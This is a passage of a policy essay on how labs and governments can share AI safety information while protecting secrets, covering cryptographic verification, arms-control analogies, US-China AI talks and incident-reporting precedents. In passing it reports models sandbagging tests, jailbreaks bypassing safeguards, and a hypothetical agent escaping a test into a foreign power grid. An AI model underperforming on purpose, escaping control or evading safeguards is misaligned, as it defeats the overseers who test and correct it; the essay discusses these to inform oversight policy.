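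An element h ends up as (hᵃ)ᵇ on one list and (hᵇ)ᵃ on the other, and these are equal. As a toy example, let h = 3, let the labs' secret powers be a = 4 and b = 7, and keep only remainders after division by 23. Lab A computes 3⁴ = 81 and sends the remainder, 12, which lab B turns into 12⁷, or 16. Lab B computes 3⁷ and sends the remainder, 2, which lab A turns into 2⁴, also 16. Real groups have around 2²⁵⁶ elements, so nobody knows a practical way to recover the secret powers.

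At the end, three results match, and each lab knows which of its own accounts they belong to. The other 997 look like random numbers. Lab A can't test a guess on its own computers, because it would need lab B's secret power. Each lab calculates only about 2,000 powers, which takes a modern computer less than a second.

The mathematics doesn't stop a lab from lying about its list. Lab A could add the phone numbers of everyone in a university department and learn which of them lab B suspects. If the labs limit each list to 1,000 entries, trying all ten billion ten-digit numbers would take ten million comparisons, but a lab could still test a few targeted guesses. The labs would need a contract that limits the lists to accounts with recorded evidence of misuse, and an auditor who sometimes checks the evidence. They would also need a legal basis for sharing the three matches, which identify people.

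In theory, a lab and an evaluator could use multi-party computation to test a secret model with secret questions without an enclave. But the computers have to exchange messages throughout the calculation, which slows it down. *PUMA* (Dong et al., 2023) reports about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Later work may be faster, but an enclave runs at close to normal speed.

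### Inspecting warheads and data centres

A treaty on AI might allow a country to run existing models but forbid it to train stronger ones. Inspectors would then have to find out what the country's chips were doing, while the country tried to hide its models, its customers' data and its building security. Arms-control experts have worked for decades on the similar problem of how to let inspectors confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without revealing how to build one.

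The plutonium in a nuclear warhead gives off gamma rays, and a full measurement of them would reveal details of the warhead's design. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed detectors with an information barrier, a sealed system that analyses the measurement and shows the inspector only a green or red light. A green light might mean that the container held more than a certain mass of weapons-grade plutonium. The project ended before inspectors could use such a device under a treaty. The country being inspected could have fooled a simple version with a lump of plutonium that wasn't a warhead.

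In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed comparing each object with a warhead known to be real, such as one that the inspector picks at random from a deployed missile. Their method never records the secret, so it doesn't need a barrier to hide it. They explain the idea with a host who has two cups of marbles and wants to prove that both contain the same number, say 37, without revealing the number. The host secretly puts 63 marbles into each of two buckets. The inspector decides which cup to empty into which bucket, and then counts 100 marbles in each bucket.

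If the second cup held only 30, the host would have to put 70 in the matching bucket. Half the time, the inspector would pour each cup into the other cup's bucket and count 107 and 93. A host who cheated in ten rounds would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of escaping detection.

In the real design, the cups are images made by sending neutrons through the two objects, and the buckets are detectors that the host has preloaded with the negative of the expected image. If an object is genuine, the image and its negative add up to a uniform grey. Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested this in computer simulations. In 2016 Goldston, Glaser and two colleagues used it in the laboratory to tell apart arrangements of metal cubes, which is still far from inspecting a warhead.

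For AI, Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) outlines a similar procedure. Chips would occasionally store a hash of the model they were training. The country would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would check hashes from randomly chosen chips against those records. A computer cluster that both sides trusted could repeat short segments of the declared training. An information barrier around that cluster could reveal only whether the results matched.

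The results might not match exactly even if the country were honest. Computers round after every step, so the order of the steps matters. For example, in a common number format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, but 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Chips that split up the work differently therefore get slightly different answers. Inspectors have to accept small differences, which a cheater can try to exploit.

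A cruder method is to limit how fast chips can send data to each other, as the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests. Chips that train a model together have to exchange their corrections to its weights. For a trillion weights at two bytes each, the corrections come to 2 terabytes, which would take more than four hours to send over a link of one gigabit a second. Answering a user's question requires sending only a few kilobytes between groups of chips. An inspector can check the cables without learning anything about the model. But newer training methods exchange corrections much less often, and reinforcement learning consists largely of generating answers, which looks like ordinary use. Where no method gives enough assurance, the draft treaty would require the country to switch the chips off.

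Cryptography and secure hardware don't help if a country hides a data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends using cameras and suppliers' records and checking building plans for hidden rooms. It also warns that developers increasingly spread training over many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that many of the ideal technical methods aren't feasible yet, but physical inspections can often take their place.

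Greater access exposes more confidential information, which industries have resisted before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets. The paper proposes inspecting only the largest computing clusters.

The inspection equipment is itself a risk, because each side may suspect the other of tampering with it. A host could build a device that shows a green light whenever it receives a hidden signal. An inspector could build one that leaks secrets through tiny delays before the light comes on. Even if the two sides build the device together, either might hide such a backdoor.

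One defence is to build ten copies and let the inspector choose one to use and several to take apart. A host that rigged every copy would probably be caught, and if it rigged only one, there would be a one-in-ten chance that the inspector used it. This works only if people can understand the copies they take apart. For warhead inspections, Moritz Kütt and Glaser proposed in 2019 to use the 6502, a 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors, which experts can examine under a microscope. Its makers also had no reason to sabotage arms control inspections decades later. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and nobody could repeat a modern AI calculation on a 6502. The two sides might use simple chips for the locks, hashes and lights, but they would have to trust a complex chip to do the calculation.

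### What a correct answer leaves open

All of these tools can give a correct answer to a badly chosen question. In the pathogen case, a model might refuse 1,000 direct requests in a secret test and still give dangerous advice after a long series of innocent ones. Secrecy makes a poor test harder to notice because other researchers can't read the questions. After each test, an evaluator could publish a random sample of the questions and replace them with new ones. Some models also deliberately underperform on tests, as Schnabl and colleagues point out, and an enclave would certify the misleading score.

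A lab might also test one model and sell another. Song lists ways a provider could save money without customers noticing, such as switching to a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights less precisely or giving the model less time to reason. Schnabl and colleagues deal with this by running the model in an enclave during ordinary use as well. Each answer then comes with a signed statement that links it to the hash of the tested model, and changing a single weight would change the hash.

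However, the hash of the weights doesn't cover a filter that runs outside the enclave, and in the pathogen case the filter failed. Every update to the model would also need a new test. A lab that uses a model only internally, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, has no customers who could ask for such a statement.

Even a correctly computed score reveals some information, and the amount grows with every run. A score out of 1,000 carries at most about ten bits. An evaluator who wrote malicious code to extract the Cambridge team's compressed model, ten bits at a time, would need more than three billion runs. But a lab that submitted a fake model designed to pass only the questions that mention anthrax could learn from a single run how many such questions a secret test contains.

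Evaluators can limit the number of runs, accept only a model that the lab committed to beforehand, and round the score or add noise as in differential privacy. The number of proofs also needs a limit if they aren't fully zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of Sable's proofs would be enough to reconstruct a model's weights, so a lab that proved every answer in a 20,000-question test would reveal enough to reconstruct its own.

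## What can allied and rival governments tell each other?

Cryptographic checks are still too new for most diplomacy, so governments mainly exchange safety information in meetings, reports and messages. A government chooses what to share but can't control what the recipient does with it. Allies accept this risk for some secrets because each can punish a leak by sharing less in future. This threat deters rivals less because they share so little already.

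### The network of AI safety institutes

Nine countries and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the British institute became its coordinator. The new name omits "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names.

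The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise in time for the founding meeting. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on academic knowledge, on several languages, and on whether it invents facts when it should answer from a supplied text. They found that small differences in method could change the scores. For example, a model may score higher at an institute that lets it reason before answering than at one that doesn't.

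Singapore led a second exercise in early 2025 that tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The participants also compared an AI judge's verdicts with those of human reviewers and found that the judge's reliability varied too.

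The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on hacking. The published papers on the second and third exercises don't list the United States among the participants.

These exercises put few secrets at risk. Many of the models were open to anyone, none of the tests covered biological or nuclear weapons, and the tasks for agents came from public benchmarks. In the third exercise, the members focused on how to run such tests and said little about the models' capabilities. So a government that wants to know whether a new model can help someone make a pathogen learns only how to run its own test more reliably.

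The American and British institutes have shared much more with each other. In late 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The tests covered biology, hacking and software development. The American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases. Each institute had its own agreement with each lab, so neither had to ask the other for a company's secrets. Thurnherr would limit this kind of sharing to trusted allies.

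Allies can also exchange classified information, but usually in pairs or small groups that have signed a security agreement. The Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) routinely exchange intelligence. Four of them belong to the network, which has six other members. A country that receives intelligence normally needs the consent of the country that supplied it before passing it on, so a warning to the whole network can include only what the supplying country agrees to share with all ten members.

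Intelligence agencies can still turn some of their knowledge into general advice. In April 2024 the Five Eyes' cybersecurity agencies published guidance on running AI systems securely, including how to protect model weights, without having to reveal which attacks had prompted it. But even close allies sometimes refuse each other access, as the British testers' difficulties with American models in 2026 suggest.

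### What Cold War rivals shared

In the early 1960s, American engineers began fitting nuclear weapons in Europe with permissive action links, so that nobody could set off a weapon without a code. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech that American officials wanted Moscow to notice.

The early links were little more than combination locks, so Soviet engineers could build their own version from a short description. Knowing that a weapon has a lock doesn't help a thief who lacks the code, and a lock doesn't make the weapon more powerful. Later, engineers built the locks deep into the warhead, so a useful description of them would have revealed how the warhead worked.

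Many AI safeguards are more like the later locks, because developers train refusals into the same weights that answer ordinary questions. A simple rule is more like the early locks. For example, one government could advise another to have two people approve any test that gives an agent internet access, without revealing anything about the agent.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but in the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The Americans wanted to lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. The Soviet government preferred distant earthquake sensors.

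The United States and the Soviet Union tried both methods in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. The treaty came into force in 1990 with a protocol that allowed both methods.

The visitors learned the size of an explosion that the host had prepared for them, but never examined the bomb. The protocol also let the host fit a device that stopped the cables from carrying signals unrelated to the measurement, much like the information barriers later developed for warhead inspections.

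An explosion has a definite size, so two good methods should agree on it, but a model's measured ability to help with a weapon depends on how well the testers draw it out. A host could also present a weaker model than its best. The United States and China could still copy the experiment's basic idea by separately testing the same open-weight model and comparing their scores. They would learn whether their methods agree without showing each other an unreleased model.

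The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, limits the instruments on surveillance flights. Ordinary photographs may show detail no finer than 30 centimetres, which is enough to tell a tank from a truck. The country being observed can examine the aircraft before the flight and send its own staff along, and any member can obtain copies of the pictures.

Under the Open Skies Treaty, engineers can check a camera by photographing a marked target on the ground, because its lens stays the same during the flight. Nobody can certify a test of an AI model in this way, because a new prompting technique may reveal more capability with the same questions. The treaty also needed political support that did not last. The United States left in 2020 after accusing Russia of obstructing flights, and Russia left the following year.

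An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) compares the US-China plans to confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and understand each other better. The Soviet and American governments set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they agreed to create permanent centres for reducing nuclear risks, and in 2013 Russia and the United States extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

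Governments can safely share a hotline because it carries only what the sender chooses to send. But the receiver can't tell from the hotline whether a message is true, and either side can stop using it. Russia, for example, announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its forces under a European agreement, according to War on the Rocks. The article also warns that governments can start to treat the negotiations as an achievement in themselves.

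### The United States and China since 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry and wanted the United Nations to take the lead in governing AI. The two sides issued no joint statement.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither had to explain how his country's command system worked, which made the promise easy to give but also meant that neither country could check whether the other was keeping it.

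Presidents Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formally establish one, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry counted the meeting as the first AI dialogue, held under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

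Trump and Xi confirmed the plan in Washington a few days later. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, lists a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. The White House announced the same dialogue and channel but called the technology "super intelligence" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), said the leaders had agreed on that term. The Chinese name for the talks is the China-US AI Dialogue.

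The governments also disagree about how much such talks should cover. At a briefing on 28 September, a foreign journalist suggested that the new arrangement reflected America's preference for focusing narrowly on safety and warnings, and asked whether China was changing its position. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

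Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University was more enthusiastic about the narrow approach. He told Lim and Kok that an alert system does not require the two countries to trust each other first, because it starts from weaknesses they share. George Chen, of the American advisory firm The Asia Group, told them that Beijing sees Washington's "zero sum" attitude as the main obstacle to cooperation. For their part, three US agencies had accused six Chinese firms on 8 September of copying American models through distillation, an accusation China called groundless.

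On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest account of the planned exchange. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", and to have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Secretary of State Marco Rubio sounded less certain that day. IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) reports him saying that the two sides had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce.

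Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The account mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. Trump announced the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of them. Bessent later said that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes such an agreement.

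The dialogue has therefore met at least once, by the Chinese ministry's count. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round. It is unclear whether that meeting took place or whether the incident channel is working. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

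US and Chinese military officers have been talking more regularly. According to *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026), the two defence ministries discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a group on accidents at sea met in Shanghai later that month. These officers may be better able than trade negotiators to answer an urgent call, but they are less likely to know what a private lab's AI agents are doing.

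### A notice about an escaped agent

Suppose an agent built by an American lab escapes from a test and enters the network of a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers see an intruder from the United States in a system that a military attacker would want to control. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche as saying it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an incident wasn't a deliberate attack.

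The American government could send a short notice:

| What the notice contains | Why China needs it | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A company's agent entered the network, and the government did not direct it | To consider an explanation other than an attack | An American model can break into this kind of network |
| The systems it entered and the times of its activity | To find the intruder | How long the lab took to notice |
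| The internet addresses and files it used | To separate its actions from anyone else's | Part of the lab's computer infrastructure |
| Whether it is still running, and when the lab will stop it | To judge the immediate danger | How well the lab controls its agents |
| A person to contact and the time of the next message | To ask questions | Very little |

The notice can leave out the model's name, training, instructions and chain of thought. Chinese engineers would need some of these to understand why the agent escaped, but not to decide whether they are under attack. They could reconstruct much of the agent's method from their own logs, so the list of addresses would mostly save them time.

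A real attacker might send the same message, so the notice should include things that China can check. If the lab promises to stop the agent at 14:00 and the activity ends then, China learns that the sender controls it, but this doesn't prove the break-in was an accident. The list of addresses gives more protection because the notice doesn't explain intrusions from any other address, so an American spy agency would find it harder to use the notice as cover for its own operation.

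Deciding what to say about how the agent got in is harder. If it used an unknown flaw in common software, the Chinese company needs to know about the flaw to close it. But the NSA might be using the same flaw to gather intelligence, and China's agencies could use it against others. The American government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws or keep them secret. Chinese rules from 2021 require suppliers of network products to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Telling the software's maker is usually safest, because the maker can repair the flaw for everyone. But a repair takes time, and the power company remains exposed until then.

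The notice could also expose an intelligence source. Suppose the lab doesn't know that its agent has entered the Chinese network, but American spies inside the network have seen it. If the American government warns China within the hour, Chinese officials may wonder how it knew. The government could instead give the lab just enough information to search its own logs, then send China only what the lab finds. This protects the source but delays the warning, which could allow the crisis that the channel is supposed to prevent.

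China would reveal something by replying. If its officials said they had already removed the agent, they would show how quickly they can detect an intruder. If they asked about one substation, they might show which one they were most worried about. It would be safer for them to simply acknowledge the message, then ask questions about the agent and not about the network.

The same notice would work if a Chinese company's agent entered an American hospital. The two governments would have to agree beforehand on which events require a notice. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in The Straits Times whether an "incident" might be a stolen model, a break-in or a market crash. A list of examples would reveal little and could prevent arguments later. Sun recommends classifying incidents in advance, naming contacts and agreeing on emergency procedures.

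A communication channel also helps only if the other side answers. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to Lim and Kok. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. His ministry said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Some Chinese analysts also suspect that crisis hotlines encourage American forces to take more risks near China, because those forces expect to resolve any incident by talking. An AI channel might avoid some of these problems because most messages would concern a company's mistake rather than a military operation.

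### Will the government know about the incident?

Critics object that no federal law requires American labs to report most of what governments would share through the channel, so the US government might not know about an agent it needs to warn China about. In the Medicare case, OpenAI found the break-in late and then chose when and how to tell Australia.

California normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Its definition of such an incident emphasises deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not count. The reports also go to a state office that doesn't conduct diplomacy. Bessent insists that labs are responsible for what their agents do, and said in September that they "need to take responsibility for themselves," according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Holding labs responsible doesn't ensure that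 anyone in Washington hears about an incident in time.

Labs may report voluntarily, since a company whose agent has entered a foreign power grid will want its government's help. They have less reason to report a near miss that could embarrass them. A narrow federal rule could solve most of this problem by requiring a lab to report within hours when its agent enters a foreign network without permission. The lab could send only the facts needed for the notice and withhold the rest of its log.

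China's government has more power than the US government to obtain the facts. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure in China have had to report serious cyber incidents within an hour, and other network operators normally have to report them within four hours. These rules mainly concern harm to the operator's own systems, so they may not cover a Chinese AI agent that causes trouble abroad. They also don't require officials to tell another country, so the Chinese government may decide to keep what it learns secret. The US government may not have the information it needs to send a warning.

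Private companies have no role in the plans announced so far. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok that companies on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If both countries required developers to keep logs and be able to stop their agents, the governments would have better information to share through the channel.

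### Export controls and state secrets

American export rules apply to information as well as goods. If an engineer in San Francisco explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in the same room, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export". A lab that receives such information through a restricted exchange may need a licence before sharing it with some of its foreign staff. The rule can also complicate work with allies, because a British institute may employ people from many countries.

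Export controls do not cover most safety information. They mainly restrict the information needed to develop, make or use a listed item, such as an advanced chip, certain pathogens or some hacking tools. A description of an incident or a list of risk thresholds would rarely contain such information, though the biological passages in the pathogen case might.

The rules don't cover information that anyone can freely obtain, or research that scientists intend to publish. A restricted exchange loses these exemptions because it limits who can read the material. A lab may therefore be free to publish a controlled method but need a licence to send it privately to one Chinese researcher. Publication is legally the simplest way to share many safety methods with China, even where a private message would be less dangerous.

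Since 2022, the controls on hacking technology have exempted information exchanged to report a software flaw or respond to a cyber incident. This exemption would cover much of what a lab might tell a Chinese company about an escaped agent. Lawmakers or officials could write a similar one for AI incidents that involve no hacking, such as the pathogen jailbreak.

Stricter rules apply to organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that has helped to organise international safety talks. Americans generally need a licence to send these organisations even ordinary unpublished technology that falls under the rules. After the department added the telecoms company Huawei in 2019, some American engineers stopped contributing to standards meetings that Huawei attended, for fear of breaking the law. In 2020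 the department responded with an exception for standards work, which it later widened. The exception could cover work on common standards for AI safety, but it would not cover private testing.

On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times (2026). He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization told the newspaper that the two countries had to manage such disputes to keep relations from deteriorating. American officials see the chips as a source of military power, but each new restriction makes Beijing more suspicious that safety talks are connected to holding China back.

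China's revised law on state secrets, in force since May 2024, covers secrets about science, technology and the economy as well as defence. It also protects "work secrets", which fall short of state secrets but could cause harm if an official body disclosed them. A Chinese researcher may find it hard to know in advance whether a government laboratory's test results belong in either category. The penalties for guessing wrong can be severe, so the researcher has good reason to say nothing or ask for permission.

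Since 2020, China's list of restricted technology exports has also included some AI techniques, such as personalised recommendation based on data analysis. American and Chinese researchers who want to build a test together may therefore each need a licence from their own government. Officials can more easily authorise their own messages through the incident channel, but American officials still need approval to disclose classified information, as Chinese officials do for state secrets.

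The two governments could reduce the uncertainty by each publishing a short list of information that its citizens may share for safety, such as incident definitions, descriptions of an agent's behaviour and the results of tests on open-weight models. They wouldn't need to agree on a common list, because researchers could exchange whatever appeared on both lists.

### Unofficial dialogues

Experts can discuss subjects that officials avoid, because nothing they say commits their governments. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. The participants wrote a glossary of AI terms to reduce misunderstandings between Chinese and English speakers. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, China's only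 Turing Award winner. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own.

Companies have joined such talks too. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva twice in 2023. Lab staff know better than retired diplomats which safeguards work, but they also know their employers' secrets and could reveal them.

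An expert can give away know-how without handing over a document. Suppose an American engineer says that her team struggled to stop a model from hiding its reasoning, and a Chinese colleague asks what they tried. If she answers that two methods failed and a third looked promising, she may save his laboratory months of work, and he may do the same for her. Neither government can easily tell afterwards what either expert learned, and each may suspect the other of sending people to collect information.

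Private dialogues have less legal protection than participants may assume. American export rules treat a talk as public if interested people can generally attend, so a talk at an invitation-only dialogue may not qualify. Chinese participants who work for the state, or on sensitive projects, may need approval to travel or speak. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid trips to the United States, partly because they might disclose confidential information.

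Organisers can reduce the risk by agreeing on the questions in advance, having each side clear its papers at home, and publishing the conclusions. They can also keep training methods off the agenda and discuss only models that anyone can download. These precautions make the discussion somewhat less candid and discourage unprepared remarks, which are often the most useful.

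## Do restricted exchanges work, and how do they fail?

Nobody outside the AI labs can yet show that exchanging warnings has made their models safer, because nearly all the evidence comes from the exchanges themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update reports success but gives no counts, so readers can't tell from it how much the exchange achieved. The update also came out months before the attack on Hugging Face, so it doesn't show how the exchange coped with a serious incident.

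Official reporting doesn't fill the gap. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, points out that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies their agents attacked and government evaluators. Californian officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules don't require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

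Older exchanges in cybersecurity, aviation and nuclear power have much longer records.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency set up Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016 so that companies and government bodies could warn each other of cyberattacks in real time. One participant's software sends an indicator, such as an internet address an attacker is using, and the system forwards it to the others in a standard format. Joining is free and voluntary. The agency needs a company's consent before telling other federal bodies that the company sent an indicator.

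The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives these figures, which include defensive measures as well as indicators:

| Year | Participants | Items shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

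The number of items collapsed in 2022 because one federal agency stopped contributing. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the agency had unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system to AIS. The recovery in 2024 also came mainly from one source, a cybersecurity company that joined in March. It supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection.

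Participation fell partly because the cybersecurity agency had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors, according to the news site The Record. The quality of the information was a problem even while membership was growing. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) reviewed 2019 and 2020 and found limited progress in improving it. The information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats" (quoted in Inside Cybersecurity, *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*).

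For the 2025 report, the inspector general's staff asked 135 participants about AIS. Ten private organisations said it was useful and effective, but none of the federal participants replied. According to Mondaq, the inspectors general of the intelligence community and six departments reviewed sharing under the 2015 cybersecurity law more broadly and judged it adequate, though with barriers.

Members could easily join AIS and receive warnings, but they had little reason to send any. It costs about $1 million a month to run. The number of items rose tenfold in 2024, but that is almost no evidence of whether anyone stopped more attacks.

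### Confidential reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

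The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976, lets pilots, controllers and mechanics report a mistake without telling their employer or the body that could punish them. They can do this because NASA runs the system, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, pays for it.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. An analyst can phone the reporter if something is unclear. NASA then removes all identifying details, returns the strip of paper with the reporter's name and the date for the reporter to keep as proof, and destroys the original. NASA says the system has never exposed a reporter's identity.

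The proof matters because it can save a pilot's licence. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it imposes no fine or suspension as long as the pilot:

- broke the rule by accident;
- committed no crime and caused no accident;
- had no violation in the previous five years;
- sent the report within ten days.

NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000. The total has passed 2.3 million. NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts to organisations that can fix a hazard, about one for every 280 reports. In 2023, for example, an alert led the FAA to confirm that two charts showed different directions for aircraft to circle near a radio beacon. NASA can't order anyone to make a repair, and it acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, the counts also don't measure how often things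 go wrong.

The legal protection gives people a personal reason to report, which AIS does not. GovAI wants governments to try similar "safe harbours" for AI developers that report early and candidly. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, also cited aviation when he proposed a small international pilot for reporting AI incidents (*Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, The Straits Times). He suggested that countries first agree on categories of incident and what to share about each.

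Labs would be much harder to keep anonymous than pilots. Thousands of people could have sent a report about a confused pilot, but only a few companies could have sent one about hundreds of agents attacking a platform. A system closer to aviation's would take reports from individual lab employees, protect those employees from being fired, and combine several similar cases before warning anyone.

### Peer review of nuclear plants

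American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants visits each site, watches people work and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO sends its report to the company in confidence. At a private annual meeting, chief executives also hear how the plants compare, and the industry's insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

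American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 88% in 2000. Over the same period, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from around seven a year at a typical reactor to less than one. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit for this improvement, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and companies had their own financial reasons to keep plants running.

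Private criticism from peers worked much better at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania once the regulator had closed it. INPO had been criticising the plant for years when the regulator learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut it in March 1987. INPO then told the company that its whole corporate culture had to change, and the company's two top executives left in early 1988. Peer review can also miss a danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, which neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed in time.

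The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends people to inspect its members' plants, so members can't avoid criticism just by keeping quiet. They also have a strong common interest, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Frontier AI labs share that interest to some extent, but they compete much harder than the electricity companies of the 1980s, most of which were local monopolies. An engineer visiting a rival lab could learn far more of commercial value than one visiting another company's nuclear plant.

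### Why labs hold back

Suppose five labs each know of one flaw that could affect the others. Reporting it costs a lab 3, in staff time, legal risk and help to its competitors, and is worth 2 to each of the other four. Each report therefore gives the group a net gain of 4 × 2 − 3 = 5. An individual lab faces these payoffs:

| Other labs that report | If this lab reports | If it withholds |
|---|---|---|
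| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 |

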